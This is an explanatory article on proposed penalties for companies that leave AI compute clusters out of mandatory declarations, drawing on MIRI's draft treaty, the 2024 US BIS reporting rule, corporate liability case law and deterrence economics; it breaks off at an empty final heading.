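# Penalties for Companies That Fail to Declare AI Compute Clusters

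## The duty to declare a compute cluster

Penalties for undeclared compute clusters are fines and other sanctions that a state could impose on a company for leaving a large set of AI chips out of its official reports. So far they are only proposals. No treaty in force obliges states to declare the AI chips on their territory, and the international proposals remain at a conceptual or early negotiating stage, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of the technology such treaties would need. Companies already face penalties for breaking the rules of chemical weapons law, export-control law and European digital regulation, and these are the closest guides to what might stop a very rich firm from leaving out a cluster.

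A compute cluster is a set of AI chips housed together or networked to work together. Its size is usually measured against the H100, a chip from the American company NVIDIA. A cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents has the computing speed of 1,000 H100s. Size matters because a larger cluster can finish the arithmetic operations needed to train an AI model sooner. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that 16 H100s would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, while 10,000 H100s would need little more than a day. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the most advanced in 2025, took roughly three times as many operations.

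An agreement to limit training therefore has to keep track of chips, starting from a list. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that campaigns against building superintelligent AI, argue that inspectors cannot check what chips are doing without first knowing where they are. Remote checks would not solve this, since an owner could decline to install the software update they require. Tracking only newly made chips from the factory would not be enough either. New chips may soon outnumber old ones, but MIRI thinks the danger comes from the number of unmonitored chips, however small their share of the total.

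*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a scheme in which most existing chips come under control because states declare them on joining the agreement. Detection has to find any that remain hidden, which gets much harder as clusters get smaller.

### MIRI's draft agreement

The most detailed text is MIRI's draft from November 2025. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for this does not exist, and they repeat the point in the version published in a conference proceedings the following July (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2026).

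The duty to declare applies to any "covered chip cluster", which the draft defines as a set of AI chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of capacity. Chips count together if they are in the same place, if the links between separate machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if their owner networks them to run workloads jointly. A common type of server holds eight H100s, so two in one building are exactly at the limit, and adding a third triggers the duty to declare.

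Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft compares this to the cluster of a well-funded university lab, so the line is very low by industry standards. Scher and colleagues based it partly on the training limits. With sixteen chips, an unmonitored operator could reach the monitored level in about a week but would need two years to reach the banned one. Few private individuals own that many chips. A lower line would be even harder to enforce, though the draft lets the coalition's technical body move it, and the commentary mentions eight chips as a possibility. Scher and colleagues describe all their numbers as guesses that need further study.

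Article V requires each state to submit a register of its covered clusters within 120 days of the agreement's entry into force. The register must give the location, type and quantity of the chips, their serial numbers or other identifiers where available, and the connections between them. The state must update it at least every 90 days. It must also give 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips, and wait for approval. Broken and surplus chips count as working chips until the technical body certifies their destruction, which prevents an owner from reducing a cluster's declared size by writing chips off.

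The same article forbids states to "disaggregate, conceal, or otherwise reassign chips" to escape the rule. Sets of 16 H100-equivalents or fewer may stay outside declared facilities, but only if nobody networks them into a larger cluster or rotates them among sites to defeat monitoring. Without that condition, an operator could present 20,000 chips as 1,250 separate sets of 16 and declare nothing.

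Scher and colleagues' appendix on finding existing chips shows how much the register would rely on owners' own reports. It has all owners of covered clusters report to their national authorities on the first day. The authorities should be monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents immediately, those above 1,000 by day 10, and those above 100 by day 100. They have two years for clusters between 16 and 100. A state filing its register on day 120 would therefore have had little chance to check the smallest entries or notice which were missing.

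A hypothetical firm with an annual turnover of $100 billion leaves one cluster of 20,000 H100-equivalents undeclared for 400 days after its first report falls due. If national law gave operators the same reporting schedule as the draft gives states, the firm would miss five filings: the initial declaration and the updates due on days 90, 180, 270 and 360. At the draft's 2025 price, the chips would have cost about $625 million.

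### From states to firms

Treaties bind states, so the example firm would not be a party to one. A treaty duty to report generally applies to a private company through national legislation. An act requires operators to report to a national authority and sets a penalty for those that do not, and the authority compiles the reports into the state's declaration. If the act is missing or weak, the state can file its declaration on time and in good faith and still omit a cluster it does not know about.

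Scher and colleagues clearly expect such legislation. In their appendix, they call mandatory reporting by owners a foundation of the whole effort. As precedents for binding private industry, they cite the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, which put the United States' chemical weapons treaty duties into domestic law, and the changes Congress made to the Clean Air Act after the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances. They don't offer a model statute for chips, and nothing in the draft's articles, commentary or appendices appears to set a fine for a firm that fails to declare a cluster.

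The enforcement articles operate between governments. Under Article XI, a state that suspects another of a breach notifies it, and the suspected state must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China, finds a violation, it can require extra monitoring or the surrender of AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "protective actions". Protective actions could reach private firms, since Article XII allows them against a "State or other actor". They range from asset restrictions to the seizure or bombing of a cluster, but they require credible evidence of work aimed at superintelligence. A company that hid 20,000 chips and used them to run an ordinary commercial service would break the declaration rule but would not meet that test.

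Article V of the draft conspicuously lacks a penalty clause like the one in Article IX, which requires each state to empower a domestic agency to penalise researchers and organisations that carry out restricted AI research. Those penalties must be proportionate to the violation and sufficient to deter, and states must change their statutes where necessary. Scher and colleagues add in the commentary that such penalties may have to be severe, and point to the fines and prison terms in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946.

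The agreement arguably already requires states to punish concealment, because it says that each state "ensures" that its covered clusters are in declared facilities, and a state that left concealment unpunished would be ensuring very little. But it doesn't set the size of the penalty. One government could set a fine of $10,000 and another a fine of $10 billion, and both could say that they had complied. This omission is probably not deliberate. Scher and colleagues leave many details to annexes that nobody has yet written, and If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related version of the text, includes the drafters' admission that they are "not well-versed in international law".

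An older proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), also sets no fine for firms and no size above which hardware must be reported. It would require states to report the amount and location of "large concentrations of advanced hardware" to international authorities, under a procedure that also allows for the discovery of secret facilities. States would have to take "appropriate measures" to enforce the treaty, accept responsibility for regulating developers whose work could threaten security, and settle disputes with each other through negotiation or other peaceful means. A national legislature would have to set both the fine and the size threshold, since a company can hardly owe a penalty for leaving out a cluster if the law does not define which clusters it must declare.

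Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found a registry of chip locations in seven of them. The eighth, by Al Ramiah and colleagues, also includes chip registries according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, so registration of some kind is close to universal. The comparison does not mention penalties on firms, but this is weak evidence that the proposals lack them, because Koopmanschap and Barten covered only technical measures and left out legal questions and the institutions that would punish violations. At least one proposal, by Belfield, includes national regulation scaled to computing power as a separate pillar alongside an international agency.

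### Reporting in the United States, 2023 to 2025

The United States began requiring such reports without a treaty. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, directed the Secretary of Commerce to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a potential large-scale computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. In January 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs American export controls, sent a first mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop powerful models. In September it proposed a permanent rule (Federal Register, 2024).

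The rule would have covered clusters that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second and whose machines were linked at more than 300 gigabits per second. The computing threshold equals about 101,000 H100-equivalents in 16-bit arithmetic, the format MIRI uses to define its unit, and is more than 6,000 times the MIRI line. Counting in faster 8-bit arithmetic would halve the figure, but the example firm's cluster of 20,000 would have been exempt either way. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and clusters, all of them "well-resourced technology companies".

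Those companies would have notified BIS every quarter of their plans for the next six months. BIS would then have sent questions, and the companies would have had 30 days to answer, 14 days to correct an incomplete filing and seven days to clarify an answer. After a notification, a company with nothing new to report would still have had to confirm this for seven quarters, so that silence would not count as compliance. The rule applied to American companies, including their foreign branches, whereas the MIRI draft has each state declare the clusters within its own jurisdiction. But the rule did not ban splitting clusters.

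The proposed text named no penalty, but JD Supra's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models*, a legal briefing, warned companies of "civil and/or criminal penalties" for missing the deadlines. BIS relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the President demand information from industry for national defence. Section 705 makes it a crime to wilfully withhold such information, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is negligible for a company that can afford 100,000 H100s, so any deterrent effect would have come from the prison term and the embarrassment of a prosecution.

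The duty to declare a compute cluster was never tested under the permanent rule. The rule was still only a proposal in November 2024, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies. On 20 January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order, including the instruction that the rule would have carried out. The Defense Production Act still gave the government the power to demand information.

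The phrase "civil and/or criminal" covers sanctions that work differently. A criminal penalty follows a conviction. Prosecutors have to prove the offence in court beyond reasonable doubt, often including the offender's state of mind, as the word "wilfully" in section 705 requires, and the court can send individuals to prison. A civil penalty is a sum owed to the state for breaking a rule, and it requires no conviction. In American law the government usually has to show only that the breach is more likely than not, and many statutes apply whether or not it was deliberate. An administrative penalty is a fine or other sanction, such as the loss of a licence, that an agency imposes itself, usually with a right of appeal to a court. Civil and administrative penalties overlap, since a fine that an agency levies by its own order is commonly both, though only a judge can impose some civil penalties.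 To convict the example firm under a law like section 705, prosecutors would need evidence that it had left the cluster out on purpose. Under a civil rule without an intent requirement, the five missing filings could be enough for a penalty.

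## Missing, false and badly documented declarations

A company can break a declaration law by leaving out a cluster, filing late, omitting some of the facts, stating false ones, splitting its chips so that no set reaches the threshold, or failing to keep the documents that an inspector would need. A statute has to name these breaches separately because they leave different evidence, and an authority that can't prove one may still be able to prove another.

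| Breach | What the operator does | Example for a cluster of 20,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| No filing | Files nothing | The authority has no entry for the site |
| Late filing | Files after the deadline | The declaration arrives nine days late |
| Incomplete filing | Leaves out a required fact | The declaration gives the location and number of chips but not the network links |
| False statement | States something untrue or conceals a material fact | The operator declares 2,000 chips |
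| Splitting | Divides the chips to keep each set under the threshold | The operator spreads the chips over many small sites |
| Record-keeping failure | Does not keep the documents behind the declaration | The operator has no delivery notes or serial numbers |

American exporters already face a list like this. They must report shipments electronically, and a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, *False or fraudulent reporting on or misuse of the Automated Export System* (2018), sets a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for failing to file or for giving false or misleading information. The penalty for filing late is up to $1,100 a day, to a maximum of $10,000. The wording was the same in February 2026. A filing more than ten days late counts as a failure to file, even if the exporter sent it in before anyone noticed. By that test, all five of the example firm's filings would count as missing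 rather than late on day 400, since even the most recently due would be 40 days overdue.

The design of the form can also change the type of breach. If the law requires one declaration per cluster, the example firm has failed to file five declarations. If it requires one declaration for the whole company, and the firm lists its other clusters, the firm has made five incomplete filings. If the form also includes a statement that the list is complete, the firm has made five false statements.

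A true declaration can later become false. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 764*, which covers the enforcement of export controls, treats every statement to the agency as continuing in effect. Anyone who has made one must correct it immediately on learning of a material change. Under a similar rule, an operator that declared 10,000 chips and then doubled the cluster could not wait until the next 90-day update to report the change.

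Legislators can deal with splitting through the definition of a cluster or through a separate offence. *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987), a decision of the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, illustrates the first approach. Banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000. On 31 occasions a customer, James McDonough, handed a teller several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000, and left with more than $10,000 in cash. The court held that each visit was one transaction because the cash changed hands once, so it did not need to consider why he used several cheques. The MIRI draft similarly treats chips in the same building as one cluster, however their owner labels them. But a definition cannot easily cover chips at distant sites with slow links between them, so in those cases the law has to depend on why the operator arranged them that way.

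### States of mind

Under a civil rule without an intent requirement, known as strict liability, the authority has to show only that the cluster existed, that the operator had to declare it, and that no declaration arrived. The civil penalties for exporters' filings appear to work this way.

Negligence means taking less care than a reasonable company would. The authority would have to show what a reasonable company would have done, such as checking its chip deliveries against its declarations. Knowledge means awareness of the facts. An exporter that "knowingly" fails to file commits a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. Many statutes also cover recklessness, which falls between the two and means disregarding a risk the company is aware of.

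Wilfulness is the most demanding standard and the least settled. It often means intentionally breaching a known legal duty. American law requires it in two close precedents for a compute treaty. The U.S. Code makes it unlawful "willfully to fail or refuse" to report under the chemical weapons act, and *Violations of the Act subject to administrative and criminal enforcement proceedings*, a federal regulation on nuclear declarations, has almost the same wording. A legislature that copied either provision would adopt the standard that is hardest to prove.

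That burden grows with the size of the company. Suppose the example firm's purchasing department knows that 20,000 chips have arrived and its engineers know that the chips form one cluster, but the lawyer who files its declarations knows neither fact, even though nobody has lied.

American courts normally attribute an employee's acts and knowledge to the company if the employee was acting within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. The Supreme Court applied this principle to crimes in 1909. According to *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm*, an article on corporate criminal liability, the principle left an obvious gap because managers could divide their staff into units so that no individual ever had full knowledge of an illegal act.

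The Bank of New England case seemed to close the gap by treating employees' combined knowledge as the company's. The trial judge told the jury that if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement, a second knew another and a third knew the rest, "the bank knows them all". McDonough and two former head tellers were not convicted, but the jury convicted the bank on 31 counts and the First Circuit upheld the convictions.

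The decision probably does less for prosecutors than this suggests. Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael (2026), in *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics*, point out that the court found the intent to break the law in one person, a head teller who had received a memo about the rule and chose not to file because McDonough was "a good customer". Their law firm advises companies, but later cases support their reading. In 2010 another appeals court refused to let the government prove fraud by "piecing together scraps of innocent knowledge" (Crowell & Moring, *"Collective Knowledge" Rejected*, 2010). When prosecutors charged the Californian utility PG&E with breaking pipeline safety law, they told the grand jury to consider the actions of all the company's employees, but the judge instructed the trial jury that it had to find a particular employee who had acted wilfully. In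 2025 a senior Justice Department official said that foreign-bribery cases should focus on individual misconduct rather than "collective knowledge theories".

A hidden cluster would give prosecutors a somewhat stronger case than most. Nyquist and colleagues find that courts have been most willing to consider employees together where the company had an affirmative regulatory duty, where "wilful" included reckless disregard, and where the facts suggested more than an innocent mistake. A duty to declare chips meets the first condition, but the other two would depend on the statute and the evidence.

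If knowledge in the example firm were scattered among the three departments, strict liability would still allow a penalty. Negligence probably would too, since a company that spends about $625 million on chips ought to have some way of telling its lawyer about them. A knowledge requirement would be met only if the court was willing to combine what the three departments knew. Investigators probably could not prove wilfulness unless they found someone who knew about the duty and let the deadlines pass. Diamantis's *Functional Corporate Knowledge* criticises the law for applying one doctrine of knowledge to companies of every size and industry, and the example firm illustrates why size matters.

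### Ratzlaf's cheques

In October 1988, Waldemar Ratzlaf ran up a $160,000 blackjack debt at a Nevada casino. He returned a week later with $100,000 in cash, and a casino official told him that the casino had to report cash transactions above $10,000. Ratzlaf then bought cashier's cheques from different local banks, each for less than $10,000.

In 1986, Congress banned splitting a transaction "for the purpose of evading" a bank's duty to report it, and a separate section set criminal penalties for "willfully violating" the ban. A jury convicted Ratzlaf after finding that he knew about the banks' duty and meant to evade it. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction 5–4. The majority held that "willfully" had to require something beyond a purpose of evasion, so prosecutors also had to prove that Ratzlaf knew splitting the transaction was illegal.

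The majority's main worry was that people split transactions for ordinary reasons. A shopkeeper might deposit $9,500 twice a week to reduce the risk of a tax audit, and other people fear that a bank's report could attract burglars. Many taxpayers legally stay under the reporting limit for gifts by giving $10,000 on 31 December and another $10,000 the next day. Justice Blackmun replied for the dissenters that "willfully" normally means only that people know what they are doing, and that anyone who splits a cash transaction to avoid a report already knows that the law regulates it. The dissenters thought the ruling would make most prosecutions difficult or impossible. The majority doubted this because a jury can infer knowledge from conduct.

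In the short run the dissenters were largely right. According to *2033. Structuring*, a section of the U.S. Department of Justice's manual for prosecutors, many pending cases had to be dropped because investigators had generally not collected evidence that suspects knew splitting was a crime. People with existing convictions also filed large numbers of petitions with the courts. Congress removed the wilfulness requirement from the splitting offence, effective 23 September 1994, just over eight months after the judgment. Prosecutors still have to prove that the defendant meant to evade the report, but not that the defendant knew the splitting was illegal.

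A wilfulness requirement would weaken a simple duty to file less than it would weaken a ban on splitting clusters. In Ratzlaf's case the banks had to file the reports, whereas a cluster's operator would have to file its own declaration. As Blackmun observed, people who know that they must report and fail to do so necessarily know that they are breaking the law. But an operator that put 16 chips in each of several hundred buildings could claim that it thought this was legitimate planning, like the year-end gifts. It might well have a letter from its lawyers saying so, and the majority noted that good-faith reliance on legal advice can negate the intent that related reporting crimes require. A compute law could avoid the problem by banning splitting "for the purpose of avoiding a declaration" and leaving out the word "wilfully".

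### Why record-keeping is a separate offence

Purpose is also hard to prove if the relevant documents are gone. Lawmakers therefore make failing to keep them a breach in itself, which an inspector can check by asking the operator for records such as delivery notes. Without such a rule, a company that had hidden a cluster would be better off destroying its records.

The best-known American example is section 78m(b) of title 15 of the U.S. Code, which covers companies with registered securities, mostly those listed on a stock exchange. They must keep books that reflect their transactions and assets accurately and "in reasonable detail", meaning the level of detail that would satisfy prudent officials in their own affairs. They must also have internal controls, which include comparing recorded assets with those that actually exist and acting on any differences. A failure is a crime only if someone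 knowingly falsifies a record, circumvents the controls or fails to implement them. Careless bookkeeping is left to civil enforcement.

For chips, a stocktake would check serial numbers against purchase records. If the example firm were listed and had kept the chips off its books, it would already be breaking this law. It would not be breaking the law if it had recorded them properly but not told the compute authority, though its accounts would then be excellent evidence of the omission.

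The Code of Federal Regulations' *Part 762—Recordkeeping* (2021) requires exporters to keep contracts, correspondence, notes and financial records for five years from the latest of several events, such as the export or a known re-export. Digital archives must log each change, who made it and when. Once an agency has asked for a record, even informally, nobody may destroy it without the agency's written permission, including after the five years are up. The Bureau of Industry and Security lists the loss of records to flood, fire or malware as an example of a minor violation.

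Similar rules would fix a weakness in the MIRI draft, which doesn't require an operator to supply serial numbers it never recorded. Scher and colleagues let the coalition's technical body require chain-of-custody records when chips move, but their articles set no general period for keeping documents. Operators may use chips for years, so the period should probably start when a chip leaves the operator's possession, not when it is purchased. The penalty for missing records can't be much smaller than the penalty for an omission, or a company with something to hide would choose to pay it.

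Records may not show who was responsible. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, addresses this by making the chief executive and chief financial officer certify each annual and quarterly report. Under section 302, they certify that to their knowledge the report contains no untrue statement of a material fact, and they take responsibility for controls that bring them information from across the company, including its consolidated subsidiaries. Section 906 requires a further certification. An officer who gives it knowing that the report does not comply faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to ten years in prison, or up to $5 million and 20 years if the officer acts wilfully.

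A compute law could require the same signature on every declaration. Prosecutors would then have a named person to investigate, and that person would have a strong motive to ask where the chips were. But the signature alone is fairly weak, because an officer who hasn't been told about a cluster can sign in good faith. Nyquist and colleagues describe this problem, in which one employee certifies that a contractor has no conflict of interest while another knows about the conflict but not about the certificate. Sarbanes-Oxley also makes officers responsible for the controls, which is probably more useful than the signature.

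### Four hard cases

Scher and colleagues add up the rated performance of each chip, whether or not it is plugged in, so 20,000 chips stored in crates in a warehouse would almost certainly count. A lawyer might still argue that the phrase "effective computing capacity" excludes them. Under the rule that the United States proposed in 2024, they probably would not have counted, because it covered only machines with fast links between them. A statute could prevent any dispute over stored chips by starting the duty to declare on delivery.

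A company can create a cluster that must be declared without buying any chips, by connecting halls it already runs. If it has 16 H100s in each of two halls in different towns, it owes no declaration under the draft. If an engineer connects the halls at 100 gigabits per second, four times the limit, they become one cluster of 32 and must be declared. The engineer may not know the rule, so liability under a negligence standard would depend on whether the company reviews network changes for this purpose. If the company had already declared two halls of 10,000 chips each, the same connection would only make its next filing incomplete. If it deliberately kept the link at 24 gigabits per second to stay under the limit, it would be acting much like Ratzlaf, who split up cash transactions to avoid a reporting requirement. The draft would still treat the halls as one cluster if they ran workloads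 together.

A subsidiary that operates a cluster and never tells its parent has itself broken the law. Whether the parent has too depends on who owes the declaration. One possible dividing line comes from the books-and-records rule, under which a company with 50% or less of the votes in another firm need only use its influence in good faith to get proper controls adopted. A company with more than 50% has no such allowance. Without such a rule, a wilfulness requirement would give parents a reason not to ask what their subsidiaries operate. Courts are reluctant to let a company benefit from deliberately keeping information separated among its staff, but someone would have to prove that the separation was deliberate.

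An operator could make an honest miscount because the draft measures chips both in trillions of operations per second and in Total Processing Performance (TPP). One H100 performs 990 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, which is 15,840 TPP. Sixteen H100s perform 15,840 trillion operations per second, which is 253,440 TPP, so the number 15,840 can mean one chip or sixteen. An operator that added up its trillions of operations and compared the total with the TPP limit would conclude that it could keep 256 H100s without declaring them. But no plausible arithmetic error would explain a failure to declare the example firm's cluster, which is 1,250 times the threshold.

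### Penalties without fault

The case for strict liability is that the operator holds nearly all the evidence. It knows what it bought, where the chips went and who was supposed to file, while the authority may have little more than a missing entry in its register. If the authority must also prove what the operator's staff knew or intended, the operator benefits from knowing as little as possible about its own chips. Strict liability removes that benefit and gives the operator a reason to keep track of them.

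The objection is that a company can take every reasonable precaution and still owe a penalty. This seems unfair, and the penalty may not deter anything, since more care would not have prevented the mistake. The problem would be worst near the MIRI threshold, where the operator might be a university lab with three servers and no compliance department.

Existing law keeps strict liability but softens it. An exporter's penalty for a missing or late filing can be reduced or cancelled if the exporter incurred it "without willful negligence or fraud", and only those who act knowingly face prison. Strict liability is tolerable here partly because the fines are small. A $10,000 fine for an innocent mistake is a nuisance, but a fine large enough to worry a company with $100 billion in annual turnover would be much harder to justify if the company had only connected the wrong cable.

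A legislature could therefore impose a modest penalty for every missing filing, regardless of fault, and reserve large penalties for negligence or worse. The large penalties would then again require proof of fault, which is where a big company is best protected. To address this, the law could presume negligence whenever an undeclared cluster is far above the threshold, and let the operator rebut the presumption by showing that it had proper records and controls. The example firm would have to do so for its 20,000 H100-equivalents, while negligence would still have to be proved against a university with 17.

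## How large a penalty must be to deter a rich firm

A fine deters a company if hiding the cluster would, on average, cost more than it brings in. The standard account comes from Becker's essay *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968), which assumes that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from using their time and money in other ways. On this view, tax evaders and burglars think the same way as other people but face different benefits and costs.

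Suppose a firm gains g dollars by hiding a cluster, and the fine is F dollars. Let p be the detection probability, meaning the chance that the authority discovers the omission and successfully penalises the firm. The firm keeps g either way and pays F with probability p, so hiding the cluster earns it g − pF on average. A risk-neutral firm, which cares only about this average, will declare the cluster if pF is greater than g, so the fine must exceed g/p.

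Suppose the example firm, which has a turnover of $100 billion, would gain $200 million by hiding its cluster. To deter it, the fine must exceed $400 million if the probability of detection, p, is 0.5, and $2 billion if p is 0.1. These figures are illustrations, since nobody knows the real gain or detection probability. The table adds other values of p and a gain ten times as large.

| Detection probability | Fine needed if the gain is $200 million | Share of the example firm's turnover | Fine needed if the gain is $2 billion |
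|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $222 million | 0.2% | $2.2 billion |
| 0.5 | $400 million | 0.4% | $4 billion |
| 0.1 | $2 billion | 2% | $20 billion |
| 0.01 | $20 billion | 20% | $200 billion |

If the law also takes away the gain, the fine can be smaller, but not by much for a firm that expects to escape. The firm keeps the gain g only if it escapes, so the fine F must exceed g(1 − p)/p, where p is the probability that it is caught. With a gain of $200 million, taking away the gain lowers the minimum fine from $400 million to $200 million at p = 0.5, but only from $2 billion to $1.8 billion at p = 0.1.

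Becker asked how much enforcement a society should pay for. Inspectors and courts cost money, but a fine costs society almost nothing beyond collection, because the state receives what the offender loses. If offenders are risk-neutral, the cheapest policy is to employ very few inspectors and impose enormous fines on the few offenders they catch. In theory, a compute authority could halve its probability of detection, double the fine and deter the same firms. Most of the objections below are reasons why this would not work.

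The fine can also be based on the harm instead of the gain. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, draw on the economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell to argue that a firm's expected penalty should equal the harm its wrongdoing does to others, which makes the fine the harm divided by p. A firm whose gain exceeds the harm would then still break the rule and pay the fine. That makes sense for a factory whose products are worth more than the damage from its waste, but a register of chips is meant to be complete, so the fine for an omission should be at least g/p.

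### What concealment might be worth

The gain from hiding a cluster is whatever the firm can earn with it that it could not earn with a declared one. This excludes the $625 million that the chips cost, since the firm would own them either way. It also excludes revenue from serving customers with existing AI models, which a declared cluster could go on doing under the draft.

Part of the gain from hiding a cluster would come from avoiding monitoring. Inspectors would check whether a declared operator's chips were running existing models or training new ones, and the operator would need approval for training runs above 10²² operations. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information, so a firm might hide a cluster just to protect its trade secrets.

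A hidden cluster would also escape the limits on use. Scaling up the draft's estimates suggests that 20,000 H100s would reach the banned level of 10²⁴ operations in about 14 hours and could perform several hundred times that amount in 400 days. The firm could use the cluster to train a model that its law-abiding competitors were forbidden to build.

A firm that secretly kept developing AI could gain a lead worth far more than its savings on monitoring. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Under a working agreement, competitors would have stopped too, so a firm that cheated could stay ahead for longer, provided it could sell the results without revealing how it got them. A gain of $200 million is plausible for a firm that wants to avoid inspectors, but probably much too low for one that wants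 a secret lead.

Confiscating the cluster would itself be a substantial penalty. Losing $625 million of chips would outweigh a $200 million gain if p were above 0.32. But chips lose value quickly, so confiscation after 400 days would take hardware worth less than the firm had paid for it.

### The chance of a penalty over several years

Inspectors who miss a cluster this year may still find it next year. If h is the chance of detection and punishment in any one year, the chance of escaping T years in a row is (1 − h)^T, so the chance of being caught and punished within T years is 1 − (1 − h)^T. If h is 10%, that chance is about 11% over the example firm's 400 days, 41% over five years and 65% over ten.

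If the gain from hiding a cluster is a single sum, such as the value of one secretly trained model, the minimum fine needed to deter the firm falls as the concealment gets longer. For a gain of $200 million and a 10% yearly chance of detection, it falls from about $1.8 billion over 400 days to about $490 million over five years. But if the cluster earns money for as long as it stays hidden, the gain grows along with the risk. The firm then has to decide each year whether that year's gain is worth that year's risk, so the fine must exceed the yearly gain divided by the yearly chance of detection, h, however long the concealment lasts. A gain of $200 million over 400 days is about $183 million a year, so the minimum stays at about $1.8 billion.

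The formula also assumes that the chance of discovery each year is independent of earlier years. In practice, a method that misses a site once will probably miss it again. Suppose that inspectors have a 20% yearly chance of finding half of all hidden clusters and no chance of finding the rest. The average chance of discovery in the first year is still 10%, but the chance over five years is 34% instead of 41%, and it can never rise above 50%. No fine, however large, would deter a firm that believes inspectors cannot find its cluster.

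A firm is fined only if the authority finds its hidden cluster and wins the case. If the authority finds half of all hidden clusters but wins only half of its cases, the probability of a fine (p) is 0.25, and the minimum fine for a $200 million gain is $800 million, twice what it would be if the authority won every case. A statute that requires proof of wilfulness therefore needs larger fines than one that does not, because more guilty firms will escape.

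### Firms that can and cannot pay

The formula does not include revenue, so a company with $3 billion in annual revenue and one with $100 billion need the same fine if they have the same gain and the same chance of being caught. This may seem odd, since a $2 billion fine would take about eight months of the first company's revenue and about a week of the second's.

The difference matters if the smaller firm is risk-averse, meaning that it dislikes a large uncertain loss more than a smaller certain loss with the same average. In Becker's model, offenders weigh the utility of money, and each further dollar lost hurts a risk-averse offender more than the one before. Suppose that two firms are worth $3 billion and $100 billion, and that utility follows the logarithm of wealth, so that losing half of it is equally painful at any size. With a gain of $200 million and p at 0.1, a fine of about $1.5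 billion would deter the smaller firm, while the larger would need almost the full $2 billion. On these assumptions, a firm more than thirty times as wealthy needs a fine only about a third larger, so risk aversion is a weak argument for making fines proportional to turnover.

A large firm can sell a secretly trained model to more customers, which raises its gain from hiding a cluster (g). It can also pay lawyers to contest a penalty for years, which lowers the chance that it will have to pay (p). These are reasons to base the penalty on turnover, which is a rough substitute for g and p when the authority can't measure either. But a rich firm that hides a small cluster for a trivial reason would then pay far more than deterrence requires.

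A large fine can also fail to deter a firm that cannot pay it, because the firm can't lose more than its assets. If those are worth A, no fine will deter it unless pA is greater than g, where p is the probability of being fined and g is the gain from not declaring. With a $200 million gain and p at 0.1, fines alone cannot deter any firm worth less than $2 billion. A start-up with $500 million in assets would face an expected loss of at most $50 million, however large the fine.

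A rich firm could shield its assets from a fine by putting the cluster in a subsidiary that leases its chips and owns almost nothing. A $2 billion fine would then bankrupt the subsidiary and leave the parent with the profits, unless the law made the parent liable too. A legislature could also require operators to deposit security in advance, or rely on penalties that don't depend on assets, such as prison for those responsible or a ban on buying more chips.

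### Managers and shareholders

The formula treats the firm as one decision-maker, but executives can decide to hide a cluster while shareholders bear the fine. Suppose an executive will earn a $1 million bonus for launching a model early and owns 0.01% of the company's shares. That executive's share of a $2 billion fine is $200,000, or $20,000 on average if p is 0.1. The executive can therefore expect to gain from hiding the cluster even though the shareholders can expect to lose.

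Arlen and Kraakman recognise this problem in publicly traded companies, where managers bear much of the burden of preventing and policing misconduct but do not directly bear the company's liability. Arlen and Kraakman still think these managers give considerable weight to profits. They see the gap between managers' and shareholders' interests as a reason to add penalties for individuals, but think it does not much change how the law should design the company's own penalty.

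Penalties on individual employees cannot replace the company's fine, mainly because few employees could pay a sum that matched the harm, especially if it were increased to account for a low chance of detection. Prison only partly solves this problem, because it is expensive and governments may be unwilling to impose a long sentence for a minor offence just because offenders are hard to catch. A company can often identify and discipline the employee responsible more cheaply than the state can, and its own liability gives it a reason to do so.

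But a very large fine can discourage a company from looking for undeclared clusters. Suppose the example firm is considering an internal audit of its chips, which would leave evidence that raised p from 0.1 to 0.3. With a $2 billion fine, the expected penalty for a cluster that employees still hid would rise from $200 million to $600 million. The audit would reduce the firm's expected fines only if it cut the chance of a hidden cluster by more than two thirds.

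Arlen and Kraakman call effects of this kind perverse, and they conclude that strict liability alone is a poor way to make companies monitor and investigate their staff. They prefer a "composite" system, with a high penalty that falls for companies that carry out defined duties to monitor and report. A company that met all of these duties would still owe the harm divided by the probability of detection. Under such a system, a firm with no inventory system for its chips would pay the full penalty, while a firm whose own stocktake had exposed the undeclared cluster would pay a lower but still substantial one.

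A newer model by Arlen and Lewis Kornhauser, described in ProMarket, concerns how countries should balance corporate and individual liability. Many American states and foreign countries limit a company's criminal liability to the acts of its board or senior management, which can shield the company and its shareholders from sanctions. Under a compute law with that limit, the example firm could escape sanctions if a regional data-centre manager had hidden the chips.

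### Late filers and very large harms

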